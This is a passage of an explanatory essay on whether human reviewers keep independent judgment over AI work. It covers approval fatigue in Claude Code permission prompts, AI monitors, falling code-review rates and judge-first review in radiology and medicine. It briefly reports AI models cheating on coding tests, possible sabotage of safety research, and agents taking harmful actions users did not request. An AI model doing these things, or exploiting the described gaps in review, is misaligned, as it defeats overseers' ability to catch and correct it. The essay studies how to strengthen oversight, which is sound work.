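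A person can be a more independent check than another model, as Shi and colleagues found when they compared the errors of people, Sonnet and Gemini. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a larger study, of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI models alone, because the two made different errors, which could cancel out. This is evidence for combining separate judgments, not for showing a person the AI's answer and asking whether they agree.

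### The errors that training leaves behind

Shared blind spots could grow as developers train AI systems to satisfy human reviewers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about a plan to have AI agents research whether the next generation of AI is safe. The paper argues that even without sabotage, the agents' honest mistakes could convince researchers that a dangerous system is safe.

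Training on human approval can lower a reviewer's catch rate if it mostly removes the mistakes that people notice. Suppose there are 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and she catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, or 60 in all. Training then removes 45 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones, leaving 5 obvious and 40 subtle. She catches 16 or 17 of these 45, so her catch rate has fallen from 60% to 37%, although she is as skilled and careful as before.

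In this example, training has also made the work safer, because she now misses about 28 errors, down from 40. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't show by itself that anything has gone wrong. But if training had made the 45 obvious errors subtle instead of removing them, she would miss 67. The experiment by Wen and colleagues looks more like this second case, because training raised people's approval of answers but hardly made the answers more correct.

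Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect AI errors to be hard to find. An agent may make a mistake that no human researcher would make, such as choosing a file name that reveals to the AI under test that it is being tested. Reviewers may not think to look for such mistakes. The agents may also produce too much research for people to read carefully, or arguments that people cannot follow.

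Even correct research could lead to a wrong conclusion about safety. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest an AI is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption about how AI systems behave, they provide much less evidence than ten independent results. AI agents that share training data and parameters could easily make the same assumption, and human reviewers may share it too.

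Most of this has been argued rather than measured. Bowkis and colleagues point to false but convincing mathematical proofs and to AI models that cheat on coding tests, but they note that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The argument also depends on how much of the research requires judgment. If a computer can check a proof completely, it doesn't matter whether a mistake in it would have fooled a person. Human approval is a poor guide only where no such check exists and people's judgment is unreliable.

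### The case for relying on AI

Researchers have tested letting AI take over part of the work in breast cancer screening, with good results. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or screening with AI. The AI sorted the examinations by risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read them, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a single radiologist read about 90% of the examinations in the AI group.

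*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a trial in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. Some tumours would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, sometimes because the last one missed them.

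*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the AI group did not do substantially worse. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

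These radiologists may well have deferred to the AI, as others did in the laboratory, but if so, the AI's contribution more than made up for it. The trial measured the combined catch rate under real conditions, which matters more to patients than how the radiologists and the AI divided the work. But MASAI compared AI-supported reading with two unaided readers, not with radiologists who gave their verdicts before seeing the AI's. It also did not test whether the radiologists could still read as well without AI.

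Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, supports reliance on AI even more strongly. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and that AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. If AI alone can match two experts, keeping people independent is worth the effort only if they find enough extra cancers.

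Averages across many fields also favour giving people AI help. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 74% of people without it. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

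That loss came from tasks where the AI alone did better than people alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. People would have done better by accepting every AI answer. In the same researchers' bird identification task, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The pattern supports handing over a task once the AI is clearly better at it.

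Newer evidence shows the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI from 420 papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Recchia and colleagues point out that the 2024 analysis found no clear loss or gain on this second comparison when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023, so the size of the shortfall is less certain than the gain over people alone.

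Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the studies may explain this. These averages are also weak evidence about rare errors, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates do not show how people's skills change over time.

### Skills that nobody needed again

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, worried when younger surgeons began to train in keyhole and robotic surgery that they would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says, surgeons can use the newer methods to deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

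This is one surgeon's recollection, not a study of patients, but the argument is sound. Time spent maintaining an old skill could be spent on a more useful one. A hospital that required every surgeon to practise open surgery for complications that no longer called for it would waste their time and might make them worse at the operations they perform.

Chehade's example concerns a skill for doing the work, but a reviewer also needs skill to notice that the work is wrong. Losing a skill is easier to accept when people without it can still see failures. A surgeon who cannot open an abdomen can still see that a patient is bleeding and call someone who can. An accountant who has forgotten how to calculate depreciation may not notice that a report is wrong, and so may never ask for help.

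### Where reliance is safe

An organisation can benefit from relying on an imperfect AI. Suppose that the AI in the earlier example usually catches 90% of errors but sometimes catches only 20%, and that the reviewer never adjusts. If errors are equally common at all times, the pair still catches more on average than the 60% she would catch alone, unless the AI is in its bad state more than half the time. This average is a reasonable guide when each error does limited damage, as with most billing mistakes, but a poor one when a single missed error could ruin the company or kill someone, particularly because the misses would be concentrated in the periods when the AI was failing.

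The organisation therefore needs to know whether the AI's errors are stable. AI-written work can change with every new model, whereas tumours do not change in response to a screening program, although the patients or the software may. Iyengar (2026) found in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that, on three sets of programming problems, wrong programs from more capable models were more likely to pass the same automated checks. For checks that produce a score, resetting the passing mark could correct much of this, but only if somebody measured the error rate again. Iyengar also found that a third of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges, so asking more judges would often have repeated the mistake.

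Outcomes also have to reveal what the reviewers missed. In breast screening, many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms and appear in medical records, but this can take years to measure. MASAI's interval cancer results came out in January 2026, about three years after the last women enrolled in December 2022. A company may hear about a double refund within days, but a security flaw can stay hidden until somebody exploits it. For research on the safety of advanced AI, Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers might learn their assessment was wrong only after releasing a dangerous system.

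Finally, somebody has to be able to take over when the AI fails. The Swedish clinics could have gone back to two radiologists per mammogram, at least while enough radiologists still had the skill. Norwegian Contractors had engineers who could design a platform by hand, whereas the accounting firm had to hire its software supplier to correct its reports. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, said at the event Tanner covered that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Discomfort alone does not show that the doctors have lost any skill, but a hospital cannot know whether its fallback works until it has tried working without the AI.

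## Are people who oversee AI systems already judging less for themselves?

AI companies have begun to publish records of how their staff and customers supervise AI agents. The records show that people intervene less often in the agents' work and let more of it run without approving each step. They don't show whether people have become worse at judging that work. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading AI company publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce. The available evidence is a mix of measured behaviour, people's impressions of themselves, and predictions.

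### How much AI writes and how much people steer

AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, with human developers reviewing what it generated, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts that company's share at more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the productivity gain, but they are a fair measure of how much there is to review.

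People can still direct work that they don't write. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. His statement is hard to reconcile with the lab's earlier one about speed, but it doesn't contradict the 88% figure, because AI can contribute a great deal while people steer it. The figure is also little evidence of how much people judge for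 themselves, since an engineer who tells an agent which bug to fix and approves the result unread has presumably steered the change.

OpenAI's researchers may have little time to read their agents' work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, by the company's figures, its research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than one in June 2026. A researcher who only reviewed would have about two and a half hours for each agent-workday.

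Anthropic predicts that human review "will become the bottleneck" if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened inside the company. A bottleneck means that code still waits for a person to review it. It would be more worrying if the wait disappeared because people had started approving changes without reading them.

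Anthropic also has an automated reviewer read proposed changes before they can go into its codebase. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website claude.ai. The people who wrote and approved the code had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer can catch some that people miss, but it would still have missed about two thirds of them.

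### Fewer comments on more code

The best public measurements of human review come from open-source projects, where anyone can see who commented on a change. Bodkin and colleagues studied AI projects at 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. For changes with signs of AI use, the share was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Human review was much rarer for accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools. It fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% when counting only continuously active projects.

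Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per 1,000 lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention.

Another of their figures suggests that reviewers may not be making less effort. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, or 2.83 times as much. If the comment rates applied to that person's code, the total number of comments would be between

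2.83 × 0.36 ≈ 1.0 and 2.83 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3

times what it was before. The calculation is rough, because it combines a typical contributor with an average over all reviewed changes. But it fits a picture of reviewers who comment about as much as they used to and have nearly three times as much code to cover.

Fewer comments per line could also have harmless causes. An automated reviewer may have removed the simple mistakes before a person looked, or AI may write code that gives people less to complain about. The researchers counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on any one change, so the rate would fall if changes became longer. The decline was almost as steep where they detected no AI use, so either they missed a lot of AI-written code or something else was also reducing comments.

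### Approval fatigue

Coding agents ask for permission before they run commands or change files, and a user may see dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes the same problem among users of the code editor Cursor.

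Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber gives an earlier figure of 93%. Most commands are safe, so these high approval rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. OpenAI's monitor refused about 1% of requests in the company's illustrative snapshot, so a user who refuses 3% could be too strict.

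Users' settings are more revealing. By June 2026, about half of command-line Claude Code users had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for an experiment. They knew it was a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the company's AI monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

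| | Monitor blocked the command | Monitor allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The people caught 15% of the commands that the monitor caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Adding their refusals to the monitor's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They worked without the monitor's help, so deference to it can't explain why they added so little.

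Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, and it must be a loss of attention, since nobody loses a skill within a single session. But people who approve quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the effect. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", or not recognised the danger.

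The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work, since the testers were in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

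People behave differently when the decision is larger. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many may do so because they prefer another design, not because they found a mistake, but the rejections show that people who click through commands haven't stopped judging altogether.

### Trusting the plan and the tests

In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers who oversaw coding agents used shortcuts to save time. They treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, although careful attention to a plan helps only if the agent follows it. They also assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are automatic checks on small parts of a program. The study describes developers as "cognitively distant" from code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix.

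Both shortcuts would have missed the double refund in the billing example. A plan to "refund customers for unused days" is sound, but it doesn't mention what happens if the payment service responds slowly. A test in which the service responds at once would pass. The reviewer would have to read the code to find that a slow response causes a double refund.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that shortcuts like these are practical. A plan takes a minute to read and can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the whole task, which someone reading the code line by line might not notice until much later. Tests are also more reliable than a tired reader for the cases they cover. But the developers were wrong to treat this evidence as proof. Passing tests are even weaker evidence if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, because the same misunderstanding can lead it to write a wrong program and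 a test that the program passes.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds long) compared with 5% for new users.

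Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise, and it counts against the idea that people stop caring. The pattern is also consistent with less supervision overall, because new users can stop the agent by refusing a request, without interrupting it.

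Users also interrupt for mixed reasons. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. If the 32% applies to experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Claude sorted the reasons into categories, so these shares are estimates.

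People also supervised harder work less. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. These questions are useful, but a person who waits for them checks only the parts of the work the agent is already unsure about.

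### Why fewer interventions are hard to interpret

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff reduced their interventions per Claude Code session from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company takes this as evidence that people gave the agent more autonomy and got better results.

The number of interventions depends on how many mistakes the agent makes and how many of them the person notices. Suppose, for simplicity, that every intervention corrects one mistake and that the agent originally made nine mistakes per session. The same fall in interventions could then happen because the agent makes fewer mistakes or because the person notices fewer of them.

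| | Mistakes per session | Corrected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 | 5.4 (60%) | 3.6 |
| The agent improves | 5.5 | 3.3 (60%) | 2.2 |
| The reviewer looks less | 9 | 3.3 (37%) | 5.7 |

A manager who saw only the interventions could not tell whether the agent had improved or the reviewer had stopped looking. The number of missed mistakes falls by more than a third in the first case and rises by more than half in the second.

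Success rates may not settle the question either. Anthropic later reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. An AI judge decided which sessions had succeeded, and one condition was that the user hadn't needed to make corrections. A session would therefore be more likely to count as a success if the user overlooked a mistake.

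Tests that don't depend on a reviewer show that much of the improvement is real. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. So the agent's improvement probably accounts for much of the fall in interventions. The reviewers could still have become less attentive at the same time, but someone would have to count the mistakes they missed to find out.

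Bodkin and colleagues, who propose auditing whether staff understand their own work, write that people who intervene often may still not understand it. Someone can keep sending code back because it crashes without ever learning how it works.

### What staff report about their own skill

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half thought they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. One person had come to spend at least 70% of their job reviewing and revising code instead of writing it.

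Some engineers worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skill to supervise Claude but may lose that skill by relying on it. One said that debugging by hand used to mean reading a lot of code unrelated to the bug, which taught people how the system worked, but that Claude now goes straight to the problem. Another worried less about losing the ability to work alone than about no longer being able to use AI safely. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen what was wrong with it.

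Others disagreed. One said that AI still made them think problems through and had sped up their learning in some areas. Another admitted to losing skill but expected it to come back if needed. A third doubted that coding would ever go back to how it was, in which case being rusty wouldn't matter. That may be true of writing code, but some engineers were worried about supervising it.

The survey can show that the respondents were worried, but it can't show whether they had lost any ability, because nobody tested them. Their answers weren't anonymous, they were recruited partly through open invitations, and they all worked for the company that makes Claude. The survey also predates the models that now write most of the company's code.

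More recent remarks are blunter. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026 that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and that researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models. A pseudonymous colleague wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask one AI to read another's output, and that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks that "I don't understand why", and that they then realize how little they know about what they have been doing. These are individual remarks, and people with strong feelings are more likely to make them. They are still useful, because people can tell more easily whether they have stopped reading code than whether they have lost skill.

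### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these habits could reinforce themselves, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent takes over the work that kept a person's skills in use, and sends plans and requests faster than the person can judge them. The person gets tired and approves whatever reads well. If the developer counts these approvals as successes, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version's work is easier to approve without thinking, so reviewers scrutinise it even less. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers measure approval but want correct work that somebody has examined.

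Fading attention is the best-supported link in this loop, based on the decline within sessions in Anthropic's experiment. The evidence that overseers lose skill is much weaker. Much of Mitchell and colleagues' case rests on people who were using AI to do a task, not supervising an agent. They cite the programmers who learned less when writing code with AI in Anthropic's trial, and brain recordings of people who wrote essays with AI. Overseeing could have a different effect, since programmers have always learned partly by reading other people's code.

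There is also good evidence that people approve fluent work. Studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Tired people plausibly do this more, but these studies don't establish that.

The step from approvals to training is largely conjecture. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. But Mitchell and colleagues describe only what could happen if developers treated careless approvals as evidence of success, and they don't identify a company that trains on permission clicks. They also say that developers are moving from human feedback towards AI feedback, which they think makes human feedback less effective as a corrective. That shift would also weaken the loop they describe, because tired reviewers'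 approvals would have less influence on the next model.

If developers train on such approvals, the next model may get more approval without being correct more often, as happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. But that experiment covered only one round of training, and its reviewers had no history of overseeing the model. Nobody has yet observed reviewers getting worse from one version of a system to the next because of how their own approvals shaped the system.

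### Objections to the argument

Some people think the effects are modest and that users will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Overseeing an agent is harder than judging a search result, but experienced users of Claude Code do seem to have adapted in one respect, by interrupting more. It is not known whether they interrupt at the right moments.

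Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records will give reviewers what they need. But explanations can be wrong or can make people trust the system more than they should. In the DeepMind study, the AI's reasoning misled people when its verdict was wrong. And no display will help somebody who has been approving requests for hours.

Last, they address the objection that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that training on people's preferences can't be the solution if people prefer agreeable, confident answers that make them less sceptical.

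Anthropic's experiment raises a harder problem for Mitchell and colleagues than any of these. If a monitor blocks 89% of dangerous commands and people refuse 14%, a company could stop asking people to approve commands and lose almost nothing. They can accept much of this, because they also want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgment, and approving individual commands may be a bad use of it.

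Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Those reviewers would need to recognise dangerous commands, but they will see far fewer commands once the monitor handles routine requests. However, the testers' results suggest that clicking through hundreds of commands wasn't teaching people much either.

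## Which review procedures keep a second judgment independent?

People who approve hundreds of commands a day add little to an AI monitor. A company can instead ask reviewers to commit to an opinion before they see the AI's, to check the work by another method, or to look at cases the AI has passed. These procedures mainly protect reviewers' independence. Some also help them stay attentive, but none can restore a skill they have lost.

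### Judging first

In judge-first review, a person examines the work alone, records a verdict, then sees the AI's view and decides whether to change the verdict. The written record matters because people can easily convince themselves afterwards that they would have agreed with the AI.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a judge-first design as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick judgments and push people to think as they decide. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the judge-first design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. In the second design, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The table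 shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI suggestion with an immediate explanation | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

With forcing, people regained a little under half of the accuracy they had lost on questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must also have rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the table implies that when it was correct, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% without. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that recording an answer works better than waiting half a minute.

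People found the forcing designs more complex. On average they also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences were not significant. But the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A company that lets staff choose the review tool they prefer might therefore weaken their review.

### The order of reading in radiology

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested judge-first review on experts. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's readings from the start, and eight recorded their own readings before seeing the AI's.

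For findings on which experts usually agree, the judge-first readers were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for readers who saw the AI's flags from the start. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% for the judge-first readers and 96% for the others. These differences are small given how few readers there were. The AI's influence was clearer on minor findings. When the AI flagged one, 65% of the judge-first readers reported it, compared with 76% of the others. For findings that needed urgent care, the gap was only two points, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully regardless of the AI's output.

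Judging first added no measurable time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the readers who judged first found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group, and felt more strongly that it slowed them down.

### What people do with their first answer

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two ways to measure how people revise. The switch fraction is how often they drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards it:

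weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If a reviewer puts the chance of a bug at 20%, sees that the AI puts it at 80% and settles on 35%, the reviewer has moved 15 of the 60 points toward the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. Neither measure shows whether the reviewer was right to change the estimate.

Fogliato's judge-first readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 findings, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The accuracy and agreement figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements, so the radiologists kept their independence but did not use many of the AI's correct findings.

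Doctors revised far more in a trial by Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. In one arm, 53 doctors gave up to three diagnoses for difficult kidney cases, then saw suggestions from GPT-5 and revised their answers in 47% of cases. They corrected 85 of the 178 answers where they had been wrong and GPT-5 was right. Only one of 69 correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

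That last result, though near-perfect, is limited evidence that the doctors could resist bad advice. The 69 cases appear to be all those the doctors first got right. GPT-5 was right 77% of the time, so it probably gave correct suggestions in most of those cases, leaving the doctors little bad advice to resist.

The trial also suggests a possible weakness in having people judge before they see the AI's answer. Before seeing GPT-5's suggestions, these doctors were right in 25% of cases, while the 44 doctors in the arm without AI, also unaided at that point, were right in 37%. The doctors without AI had somewhat more experience, and chance may have played a part. But people who know that help is coming may also put less effort into their first answer, making it a formality. Scoring first and final verdicts separately would reveal this.

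*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 American doctors, found no overall advantage in answering before seeing the AI's analysis. Doctors who saw the analysis from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it, which was not a significant difference. Both scores were higher than the 75% that the answer-first group had scored before seeing the analysis. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the analysis from the start did significantly better, by 8.9 points. The AI alone scored higher than either group, so following it was usually a good strategy. Cases took about 11 minutes, and those where doctors answered first took 57 seconds longer on average, though this difference could be due to chance.

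Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors influenced the AI. In the judge-first arm, doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen a doctor's answers. The reviewer and the AI therefore each need to form a judgment without seeing the other's, and withholding the reviewer's notes from the AI is more reliable than telling it to ignore them.

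Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer is most useful when there is a good way to settle disagreements between the two. If reviewers always keep their own answer or always switch to the AI's, one of the two judgments is wasted. They can instead settle each disagreement on its merits by running a test or asking a third person.

### Explanations, evidence and questions

Buçinca and colleagues argue that explanations rarely serve their purpose of helping reviewers see where an AI's reasoning went wrong, because assessing every explanation takes effort. People instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

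Their experiment shows how an explanation can distract from an error. When the simulated AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. It then suggested replacing another ingredient and gave figures for how each substitute would change the carbohydrates and flavour. Checking those figures could not reveal the mistake. People had to compare the meal with the list of ingredients the AI had recognised and notice that one was missing.

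One remedy is to show reviewers the evidence without the verdict. This helped people in the DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues until they gained practice. A code reviewer, for example, could see the line in question and an input that makes it fail, but no severity rating or overall recommendation. She would spend longer on each comment because she would have to reach her own conclusion.

Another procedure is to ask reviewers questions that challenge the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions to answer. The assumptions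 group accepted fewer flawed plans than the what-if group, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Such questions are easy to add, but this experiment gives little reason to depend on them.

Questions can also mislead if the AI chooses them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had an AI divide tasks into smaller questions and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. This improved results on some tasks, such as questions about a long text, but did not help people detect deception. For a conversation about gardening, the AI wrote questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An AI-written checklist could also omit an important question, so a reviewer should write down her own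 concerns before she opens it.

### Checking by a different route

British rules for checking the design of highway structures require more independence for more complex designs. A colleague of the designer can check a simple structure, but the most complex ones need a Category 3 check by a separate organisation. Its engineers start from the drawings and design requirements and do their own analysis, without following the designer's calculations. Britain tightened its rules after several steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction around 1970.

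In Germany, a state-licensed proof engineer (*Prüfingenieur*) checks the calculations and drawings for many larger structures and often inspects the work on site. Traditionally, the building authority appoints this engineer and an official scale sets the fee by the structure's cost and difficulty, so engineers have no reason to compete for the job by offering a cheaper, shallower check. Some German states let the owner hire the engineer directly, and in Britain the designer or contractor commonly hires the Category 3 checker, so payment is a weaker safeguard in those cases.

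These rules come from experience with failures, not from controlled trials, and they take a lot of work to follow because someone has to analyse the structure twice. They are still a useful guide to what has to differ between the original work and the check.

| What should differ | How a shared weakness can defeat the check | A remedy in code review |
|---|---|---|
| People | The checker defends a decision they helped to make | Choose a reviewer who did not direct the agent |
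| Method | The same calculation repeats the same mistake | Work out expected results by hand |
| Assumptions | Both sides trust the same wrong formula, as at Sleipner | Read the payment company's rules, not the agent's summary |
| Scope | The checker leaves out the part that fails, as in Florida | Let the reviewer choose which files and failures to examine |
| Payment | A low fee or a deadline shortens the check | Charge review time to a budget that the release team does not control |

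No check can be completely independent, because the designer and the checker must at least agree on what the structure is for. British and German checkers also normally use the same design codes as the designer, so they could repeat a mistake caused by the code.

A rough hand calculation takes much less work and still changes the method and many of the assumptions, but it covers only one or two quantities. The reviewer should decide beforehand how large a discrepancy would stop the work. Hartford's engineers would have found it harder to explain away their roof's sag if they had already agreed to investigate any measurement that differed from the prediction by more than, say, 30%.

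### Blind double reading

Breast screening applies some of these ideas to millions of routine cases. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is for two people to read each mammogram and a third to settle disagreements. The second reader is blind if they cannot see the first reader's decision, but British systems let second readers choose to see it.

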